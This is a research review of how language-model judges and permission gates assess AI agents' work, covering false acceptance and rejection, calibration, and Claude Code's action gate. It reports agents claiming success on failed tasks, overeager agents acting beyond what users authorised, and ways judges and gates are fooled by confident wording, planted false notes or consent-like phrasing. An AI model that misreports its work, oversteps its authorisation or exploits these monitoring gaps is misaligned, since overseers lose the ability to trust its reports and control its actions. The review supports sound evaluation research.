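Li tested whether judges accept a larger share of failures on tasks that other agents solved, since those failures may be more likely to be near misses. In the web data, the language model judges accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved.

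Li predicted the same pattern for coding patches before reading the verdicts, but found the opposite. False acceptance was lower on issues that all the other agents fixed than on issues that none of them fixed, by 48 points for Gemini, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. Controlling for the agent and the software project roughly halved these effects, but they remained clearly negative. Similar controls also halved the web effects, and only 4 of the 15 evaluators then had an effect distinguishable from zero.

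Failures on solvable tasks are therefore not always harder to catch. One possible reason for the coding result is that when few agents can fix an issue, the judge can't identify a correct fix either, so it accepts any plausible patch. The comparison within issues was necessary because strong agents' failures are concentrated on hard issues, where the judges accepted more failed patches from all agents. The uncorrected rates therefore exaggerate the effect of agent strength.

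Strong agents could still produce more near misses despite the reversal. The share of other agents that fixed an issue describes the issue, and is a poor measure of how close a particular patch came to fixing it. A better comparison would count how many of the relevant tests each failed patch passes, then compare patches by strong and weak agents with the same count. If the difference in acceptance disappeared, near misses would explain it.

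### Confident reports of success

Another explanation is that strong agents are better at persuading the judge. Agents usually end with a message describing what they did, and a judge might believe a confident message about work that failed.

The agents' messages can't explain the main coding result, because the judges saw only the patches. But many judges do see such messages, so Li also ran a randomised test of whether the messages increase false acceptance. The test used 21 agents and 100 issues. Each judge scored every patch three times: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

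Adding the agent's message changed false acceptance by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, none distinguishable from zero. With about 820 failed patches per judge, the test could rule out large average effects, but increases of 1 to 3.5 points remain possible, depending on the judge. The messages might also help some agents and hurt others, though there was only weak evidence of this for Gemini and none for the other two judges.

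In other studies, the judge reads the agent's account throughout the run and can accept false claims in it. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to apply a search filter, failed several times, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The GPT-4o judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and passed the run. In another run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. These examples show that the error happens, but not how often, or whether the judge would have caught the failures without the agent's account.

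*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies what it calls false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. The study covers 9,876 customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

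Five judges then tried to tell false successes from real ones in a sample of these conversations. Advani measured how often each judge rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts, even when Advani gave three of them the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, so the record did contain useful clues. But the clues it learned were specific to each type of customer service, and it scored only about 0.67 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

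Advani attributes the judges' failure to confident language. Three of the judges rated conversations with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure. But an admission of failure is good evidence of failure and should affect the rating, so the gap doesn't show that confident wording makes a judge more lenient than no message would. Removing the closing message is a better test, and it helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64, the largest gain was 0.08, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse.

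In a small preliminary test, Advani also rewrote agents' admissions of failure as confident claims of success, and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases. This is compatible with Li's result. A judge that can see the patch can examine the work itself, so the agent's message adds little. In a conversation, the agent's own words may be the clearest sign of whether it succeeded, so replacing an honest admission with a false claim removes real evidence and adds misleading evidence.

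Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and music, where the agents write no closing message. The best score was 0.54. But all the runs in that comparison had failed, although the agent recorded a success in some of them and a failure in the others. A perfect judge would mark them all as failures and score 0.5, so the result is weak evidence of how well judges detect failure.

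Judges sometimes recognise false claims of success. *RUIBench* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex as robot controllers. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had also received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. A failed grasp may be easier to spot in an image than a missing refund in a transcript. The judge's detection rates cover only false claims, so a judge that rejected most attempts regardless of the images could also score well.

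### Failures spread over a long run

A judge may also miss a failure because the evidence is scattered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined where errors enter long runs and found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. In 44 runs, a verifying agent had approved something wrong. The original errors included 16 bad decisions, 16 fabrications and 4 misread results. The verifier would have had to look for the source of a claimed fact to catch a fabrication, and check the state of the environment to catch a misread result.

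Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied this problem in a working agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns, a language model judge scored them, and people then read the transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring faults, and the judge had caught two of them. In a later batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the judge had flagged none of the conversations.

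According to Zhang and colleagues, the judge was better at catching errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than errors that involved several turns. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reply that confirms it may look polite and obedient, and the judge can detect the danger only by connecting the allergy to the milk already in the cart. In another, the customer asks the price of a flat white, then asks two questions about caffeine and strength before telling the agent to confirm the order. The judge has to work out which order the customer means and whether the agent still has it right. Zhang and colleagues describe the judge's success on each kind of error in words, from "medium" to roughly "none", but give no measured rates.

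The counts of two out of nine and zero out of 23 are weaker evidence about the judge than they appear. The automatic check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule, and neither the judge's scores nor its notes affected the result. The judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's voice and personalised the service, so it had no category for a wrong cart or a mishandled confirmation. It could also write a note about a suspected bug, and it did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned confirmations or the cart, and in 113 of those cases the judge marked the conversation down for brand voice.

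Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects and that the system discarded its findings. That is plausible, but they did not check the judge's notes against the human review. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. The judge had written notes on 57% of the 220 conversations, so if the two samples are similar, many of the notes were false alarms. The study therefore shows that a product can ship with a check that discards the judge's findings, but it does not show how well the judge can follow a conversation across turns.

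### Faults that never reach the judge

Some faults are not visible in what the judge reads. If an agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check, its reply to the customer may be the same as if it had followed the rules.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what happens in such cases. A script handled 100 simulated customer-support requests correctly. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by adding one fault to a correct run each time. Four of the types left the final reply unchanged: calling the wrong tool, looking up an invented product code, skipping the eligibility check and refunding the wrong amount. The fifth made the agent stop early, and the sixth added a false promise to its reply.

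One judge, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, saw only the request and the reply, so it could not detect faults that had not changed the reply. For each of the 200 runs with such a fault, the judge's input was identical to that for the correct run from which Mohammadi had made the faulty one, and it gave both the same verdict. J is therefore zero when each faulty run is compared with its own original. Overall, though, the judge flagged 109 of the 200 faulty runs (55%) and only 33 of the 100 correct runs. The rates differ because some faults could only occur in requests that ended in a refund, and this judge often flagged refund replies even when they were correct, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. As in Li's comparison within issues, the apparent result came from which cases were in each group.

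When the same model could see every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs (J = 1.00). To separate the effect of the information from that of the instruction, Mohammadi also showed it every step but asked only whether the reply was sound. J was then 0.69. The information was therefore essential, but the instruction affected how well the model used it.

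The step-checking judge rarely compared the agent's reply with the steps. In one run the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the record showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Each false promise was one of four sentences. The judge caught the one offering a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs combined. Advani studied the same kind of unsupported claim, and here the judge missed most of them even with the complete record.

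A smaller judge, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the correct ones, so it was useless despite making almost no false acceptances. Its size may not explain this result, because the two models come from different families and Mohammadi tried only one prompt on the smaller one.

Faults that a researcher inserts may also be easier to catch than those that agents produce themselves. When Qwen2.5 handled 60 requests as the agent, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi inserted. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if the matter were resolved. The judge that saw only the reply caught 11 of the 13, but it flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed,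 while the step-checking judge flagged 4.

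## When the judge rejects work that succeeded

For a typical agent in Li's coding study, the judges rejected successful patches at a lower rate than they accepted failed ones. Some judges show the opposite pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite a small maths grader, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In customer service, one of Li's judges rejected 79% of successful conversations.

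A rejection rate doesn't show why the judge rejected the work. Suppose an agent's password patch passes the tests, but a judge rejects it. The judge may have misread the code and concluded that an empty password still gets through. It may have read the code correctly but required something the developer never asked for, such as extra documentation. If it saw only the changed lines, it may have missed a function in another file that already handles a missing value. Or the patch may have a fault that the tests don't cover, in which case the judge is right and the reference outcome is wrong.

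Only the misreading directly reflects the judge's ability, so a high false rejection rate is weak evidence of a capability gap until someone has examined the reasons for the rejections.

### Misreading, strictness and missing evidence

Running a judge's proposed fix can reveal a misreading. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six small current models review short programs and propose a fix for each one they rejected. Of the 121 fixes proposed for programs that were actually correct, 35 (29%) failed the tests or did not run. A judge that replaces working code with broken code has probably misunderstood the code or the requirement, although some fixes may have failed only because they renamed a function.

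*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 accepted correct maths olympiad solutions about as often as they accepted wrong ones. Those models are now old, but newer judges may still make this error. Zhou and colleagues' work suggests that it happens because, on hard problems, a judge often compares the solution with its own wrong answer.

A strict judge can appear to have misread the work it rejects. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an inexpensive proof checker that rejected two valid proofs because they reused an earlier line of reasoning without spelling out the analogy. The checker could apparently follow both arguments. Ten of its 13 confirmed errors were acceptances of incomplete proofs, so it was not strict in general.

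A model can also build an unnecessary requirement into a grading program. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 model-written checking programs that had rejected valid work by agents. Some rejected data in a format the task allowed, and others penalised the agent for using permitted tools. The model had tested its checkers while writing them, but for eight of the 16 it had tried only solutions that happened to satisfy the extra requirement, so the tests didn't reveal the problem. The researchers chose these programs because they had failed, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

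Missing evidence had a large effect in Mohammadi's refund experiment, where the false rejections disappeared once the judge saw every step and was told to check each one. For coding agents, Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which five of six judges rejected fewer acceptable patches once they had the official test results, and two then judged every patch correctly. Test results nearly reveal the answer, so evidence could hardly help more than this.

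Farrag tried weaker evidence, showing the judges what each program returned on the examples printed in its requirement. The false rejection rate fell 1.5 percentage points from 16.0%. With this evidence, 96 rejections of correct programs became acceptances, but 57 acceptances became rejections. The small effect is unsurprising because a short program contains nearly everything the judge needs. An agent's patch to a large project depends on files the judge may never see, so missing evidence probably causes more false rejections of such patches.

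### When the judge is right and the reference is wrong

Farrag's experiment was a replication of Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). Jin and Chen gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a requirement and a program and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each exercise had one supposedly correct program and one faulty one. The models rejected many of the correct programs, and rejected more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

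Farrag found that many of the labels were unreliable. For one of the three sets of exercises, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct entries passed, as did 252 faulty ones. Farrag ran working tests and removed the programs whose labels they contradicted. Farrag then checked the 135 remaining "correct" programs that at least one judge had rejected when asked for a fix. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 had ambiguous requirements, and 23 had no defect that Farrag could find. The other 6 kept their existing classification.

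| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with working tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, labels also checked by hand-picked inputs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The lower two rows also include Java versions of some exercises, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Even so, newer models account for much of the fall from Jin and Chen's figures, and better labels for much of the rest. Many of the defects were in the Java versions, where some programs fail when a number grows too large for its data type. In 29 of the 39 cases Farrag found in the last check, a judge had already rejected the program and named the defect.

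The lowest figures depend on two choices. Farrag counted programs that fail only at such numeric limits as defective, and if they count as correct, the rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%. Farrag also searched for defects mainly among rejected programs, which could show that a rejection was right but would miss most defective programs that every judge accepted.

Asking the judge for an explanation and a fix still increased false rejection under every set of labels, though by only about two points with the corrected labels. The prompts ask for the verdict first, so the request seems to make the judge look for faults before it has written any explanation.

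### A strict judge that preferred the worse agent

Li's customer-service data come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests under a written company policy. Two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had attempted each of 155 tasks four times. The reference outcome for each attempt depends on the final state of the database. Four judges read the policy and the conversations, including tool calls and results, so they had most of the evidence the agents had.

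The judges' error rates differed widely. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations and rejected 19% of the successful ones, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 7% and rejected 79%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were in between. GPT-6 Sol was the best of the coding judges at separating good patches from bad ones, but its J on these conversations was only about 0.14, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5 mini.

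In retail, Claude succeeded in 71.1% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, a nine-point difference. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts instead put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a team that trusted this judge would have chosen the worse agent with high confidence.

Li traced the reversal to a policy rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o averaged 0.5 times per successful retail conversation and broke the rule in 43% of them. The reference outcome does not depend on this rule. In one case, GPT-6 Sol noted that Claude had correctly made all three changes the customer wanted, but rejected the conversation because Claude had combined messages with tool calls.

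GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations (about 90%) and 236 of GPT-4o's (about 68%). It cited the rule in 31.7% of the Claude rejections and in none of the GPT-4o ones. If it had accepted those roughly 110 Claude conversations, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's successes, slightly below the rate for GPT-4o. The rule could therefore explain the whole difference in rejection rates, though the judge might have rejected some of those conversations for other reasons.

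The rule about combined turns does not explain why the judge was so strict overall, because the judge gave other reasons for most of its rejections. In one of these, GPT-4o had exchanged the right laptop but had not reminded the customer to confirm that the list of items was complete. The judge also seems to have enforced the rule unevenly, since it never cited that rule against GPT-4o.

Whether these rejections were errors depends on what the team wants to measure. Li told the judges that a successful agent must follow the policy, so GPT-6 Sol arguably applied its instructions more faithfully than the reference did. The rejections were wrong if the company cares only whether customers got the correct refund or exchange, but many were right if it also cares about the rule.

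A capability gap can't explain this result. GPT-6 Sol is several generations newer than both agents, and it rejected far more successful conversations than GPT-5 mini did.

### Checking the disputed labels

Li's re-check of the coding labels covered both rejected and accepted patches. GPT-5.5 reviewed 489 patches. It could see the issue, the maintainers' fix and the tests that a correct patch must pass, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.

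| Group of patches | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests, but most judges rejected them | 86 of 175 (49.1%) |
| Failed the tests, but most judges accepted them | 41 of 175 (23.4%) |
| Passed the tests, and all judges accepted them | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |
| Failed the tests, and all judges rejected them | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |

GPT-5.5 therefore agreed with the judges on about half of the apparent false rejections, which makes the measured rates uncertain. If a judge rejects 22 of 100 patches that passed the tests, its measured false rejection rate is 22%. But if 11 of those 22 are actually faulty, the judge has rejected 11 of 89 sound patches, or about 12%. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 49.1% applies to patches that most judges rejected, not to every rejection by one judge.

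But the re-check doesn't prove that the tests were wrong. GPT-5.5 read the patches without running them, as the judges had, and language models tend to share mistakes, so a sound patch that looks faulty to two or three models may well look faulty to another. GPT-5.5 could also have marked a patch down for differing from the maintainers' fix. It rarely disagreed in the undisputed groups, but that would also happen if those patches were easy to judge.

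Farrag's evidence is stronger on this point because a program that returns the wrong output for a valid input is demonstrably defective. But Farrag studied short exercises, and nobody has yet examined the patches in Li's study in the same way.

Among the accepted patches that failed, GPT-5.5 attributed 18 of its 41 disagreements to tests that required details the issue never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. Automatic checks of web agents can be similarly narrow. Dong and colleagues describe an agent that correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing by the WebArena benchmark. In their sample, WebArena's checks had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs marked as failures. The researchers found no such errors in 24 runs from WorkArena, which inspects database records. A judge that correctly accepts wrongly rejected work appears to have made a false acceptance.

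### Whether stated confidence helps

If a judge gives a confidence level with each verdict, a team can act on the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the judge's confidence matches how often it is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines confidence as calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct.

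Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It is calibrated if 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are right. If only 42 of the first group are right, and still 24 of the second, accuracy in the first group is 70%, 20 points below the judge's confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group, so here it is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points.

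A judge that is calibrated overall can still be overconfident when it rejects. Suppose it gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence, and 54 are right, as calibration requires. If 45 of the verdicts are acceptances, with 44 right, and 15 are rejections, with 10 right, then the overall accuracy of 90% hides miscalibrated rejections that are only 67% accurate.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of 14 models choosing between pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Within the GPT-4.1 family, calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 26 points for the full model to 33 for mini and 57 for nano, while accuracy fell from 63% to 56% and 27%. If the models were overconfident throughout, these figures imply average confidence of 84–90% for all three, so the smaller models were nearly as confident as the largest but right much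 less often. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because nano's accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring may have counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, which would exaggerate the overconfidence.

The best measurement for agent tasks is in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three models attempted 100 difficult coding tasks, and the same models then estimated the probability that each finished patch was correct. When reviewing, they could read the project but not run the tests.

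| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The judge confidently rejected successful work less often than it confidently accepted failed work. Across all the ways of asking, only 11% of its estimates for successful attempts gave a chance of success below 30%, while 62% of its estimates for failed attempts gave a chance of at least 70%.

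Estimates made during a run were different. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. The estimates fell slightly more in runs that went on to succeed than in those that failed. A team that stopped runs when the estimate was low would have ended some that were going to succeed, without reliably catching the failures.

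Nobody appears to have tested whether weaker judges are more overconfident than stronger ones specifically when they reject work. Tian and colleagues compared stronger and weaker judges but did not separate acceptances from rejections, and Kaddour and colleagues used the same model as agent and judge. A test would require several judges of known ability to assess the same work, with calibration measured separately for acceptances and rejections. Li's judges gave a probability with every verdict, so similar data could be used for such a test.

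### Verdicts that change on a second reading

Some false rejections happen by chance, and the same judge would accept the same work on another attempt. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with identical inputs and the temperature set to zero. Its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the pairs. The overall winner was the same in every repetition, so the instability affected individual verdicts more than the overall result.

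Judges of agents' work can be more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether each of 774 agent reports admitted, omitted or misrepresented unfinished work. The eight verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

When Li resubmitted coding patches to the same judges, 86–92% of the verdicts stayed the same, depending on the judge and the sample. Changes to the companies' services between the two requests may have caused some of the differences. If two verdicts on the same patch disagree 10% of the time, a single verdict differs from the judge's usual one between 5% and 10% of the time. This inconsistency could account for a good part of a 10% false rejection rate, but it could not explain why some judges accept two-thirds of failed patches.

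Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote reduces random variation but not systematic error. If a judge has a 70% chance of accepting a sound patch each time, the majority of three independent judgements accepts it 78% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the majority accepts it 22% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 votes, though the 50-vote majority may itself be wrong.

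A small judge can give the same verdict on repeated runs and still be unreliable. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 both matched their own majority verdict about 99% of the time on JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on 36.7% of the pairs and Claude's on 2.2%. Stronger models also struggle when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs. People were inconsistent on about a third of comparisons in complex tasks.

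Someone else's opinion can also change a verdict, even when the judge has checked the work itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges the agent's trajectory and tools to inspect the result. In one example, a judge passed a run after confirming that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had found unmet requirements. The judge again confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved, but failed the run.

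Across four judges and five datasets, such notes reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts. More capable judges were not consistently more resistant. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in the database example. On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily led to reject good work than to accept bad work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where the agents' runs often included passing tests, which may have made a false claim of failure harder to believe.

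## Security flags raised by the look of an action

A judge that reviews an agent's actions before they run has to work out what each action will do and whether the user authorised it. Often neither is clear from the command alone, so the judge may go by how the command looks, blocking harmless actions that look dangerous and allowing harmful ones that look routine.

### Appearance, effect and authorisation

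Suppose the agent that fixed the password fault runs `git push --force`. Git keeps the history of a project's code, and this command replaces a branch (a separate line of work) on the shared server with the agent's version, so any changes that exist only on the server disappear from the branch. The command is harmless if the developer asked the agent to force-push a branch that nobody else uses. But if the developer only asked it to clean up the repository, and a colleague added work to the branch that morning, the command removes that work without permission.

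A pattern-matched flag is a warning triggered by surface features of an action, such as the `--force` option, rather than by its effect or whether it was authorised. A judge that flags every forced push will protect colleagues' work from being overwritten, but it will also block forced pushes that the developer asked for.

Surface features are sometimes enough to identify a threat. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes threats with a fixed signature from threats that depend on intent. A command to delete every file on a machine is dangerous whoever gives it, so a simple rule can catch it. But `kubectl get secret`, which reads a stored password or key from a cluster of servers, may be part of debugging or of a theft. If the text is the same in both cases, a rule that reads only the text must give both the same verdict, so its J on such pairs is zero, as it was for the judge that saw only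 identical replies in Mohammadi's refund experiment.

To test this limit, Yang wrote extra rules for cloud services and tried them on new commands. Accuracy rose from 48% to 56% overall, but did not change in three categories where the verdict depends on intent. Four language model judges scored about 84–85% on the same commands. Unlike a fixed rule, they can assess whether sending data to a particular address makes sense for the task.

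A harmful action can also look harmless. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which Claude Code's gate allowed the exact command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The user had presumably not authorised these effects, which were not visible in the text of the commands. The two examples do not show how common this error is.

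### How Claude Code's gate decides

Anthropic's gate, which it has described in unusual detail, is meant to avoid judging actions by their appearance. Anthropic instructs the judge to consider an action's real effect as well as its wording, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Claude Code first applies fixed rules. These immediately allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the judge.

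The judge first gives a quick one-word verdict, and only the actions it flags get a second, reasoned review. In that review, the judge compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, such as those covering mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and running production deployments. It then checks for exceptions and considers what the user asked for. Claude Code stops the action only if the second review also ends in a block, and it gives the agent the reason.

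Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. In an overeager action, the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. In one incident, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False acceptance, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
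| False acceptance, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look can clear a flag but never add one, so it can only lower false rejection and raise false acceptance. On the real actions, J falls from 0.85 to 0.83. The second look is still worthwhile for most users because harmless actions greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and blocking one in twelve harmless actions would make the agent tiresome to use.

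The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, and sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the gate may miss those more often.

### Misses that look like consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised that an action, such as a forced push or a deletion, was dangerous, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), which does not mention force-pushing. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

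These misses also come from judging by appearance. The judge found something that resembled consent and did not check what it covered. A judge that blocks every forced push makes the opposite error for the same reason, because it does not compare the action with what the user allowed. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the judge's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

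According to Anthropic's current documentation, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises a forced push, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. Anthropic's *Permission modes* adds that the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so general permission to force-push is not enough.

Some of the gate's rules deliberately rely on appearance. Until an organisation lists its sensitive systems, Anthropic has the judge treat any host or namespace with "prod" in its name as sensitive, since the name often means that real customers depend on it. Another rule has the judge block deletions whose target is a variable. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the variable's value may have come from earlier command output, which the judge never receives, so the judge cannot check the target. Such a block is not evidence that the deletion would do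 harm.

Other rules now depend less on how an action looks. According to Anthropic, early versions blocked every direct push to a project's main branch, while later ones allow the push and check its content. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now also reports to the judge whether any exists.

The default judge has changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Anthropic says recent versions also let the user choose another model. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the requests to the session's own model, and the documentation does not identify the reviewing model. The error rates in the table are for Sonnet 4.6 under the launch rules, so they may not apply to the gate people use today.

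### Why most flags are wrong

A gate with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the actions it blocks. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the gate has the error rates that Anthropic measured.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9.3 of 10 | 8.3 of 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 of 9,990 | 40 of 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.1% | 17% |

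Only about 1% of the quick filter's flags are right. The second look removes more than 800 false alarms at the cost of about one dangerous action, which raises the share to about 17%. (It is a coincidence that the gate also misses 17% of overeager actions.)

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous. With the same gate, about 2% of the final blocks would be right if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, and about 68% if 100 were. A team that finds most of its blocks are mistaken can't conclude that its judge is poor, because its agent may rarely do anything dangerous. For half of the blocks to be right with 10 dangerous actions, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.08%.

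False alarms also accumulate over a long session. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, a session with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. A wrong block often does little harm, because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

### The gate compared with human approvers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study comparing the gate with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the agent's real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the gate blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the gate allowed. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed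 the same.

The comparison probably makes the gate look better than it is. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The commands were clearly dangerous, so a judge could recognise many of them by appearance, and the study did not test the harder question of how far a user's consent extends. The published comparison also omits how often the testers and the gate blocked harmless commands, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

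Data from real sessions give some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the gate. But people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research test the gate with artificial attacks. After Anthropic gave the judge more information, such as whether a code repository was public, the share of attacks it wrongly accepted fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

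### Requests that leave the limits unclear

An outside test found far more misses. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Many requests did not make clear exactly which items the agent could act on, but the researchers had a list of permitted items for each request. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

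The gate allowed 115 of the 142 actions that affected forbidden items, a false acceptance rate of 81.0%. The fixed rules allowed 51 of these without sending them to the judge. Of the actions it reviewed, the judge allowed 64 of 91 forbidden ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%). That gives a J of −0.02, so its verdicts on these requests were no better than chance.

The gate seemed to block actions based on how they looked. It blocked 12% of forbidden actions on low-risk systems and 25% on high-risk ones, such as production. For permitted actions, the share rose from 9% to 35%. The gate also blocked commands with many targets more often than commands with one, although the pattern was weaker within each kind of task. Ji and colleagues conclude that the judge probably relied on rules of thumb about scale instead of verifying each target. They also stress that their 81% is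 not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side.

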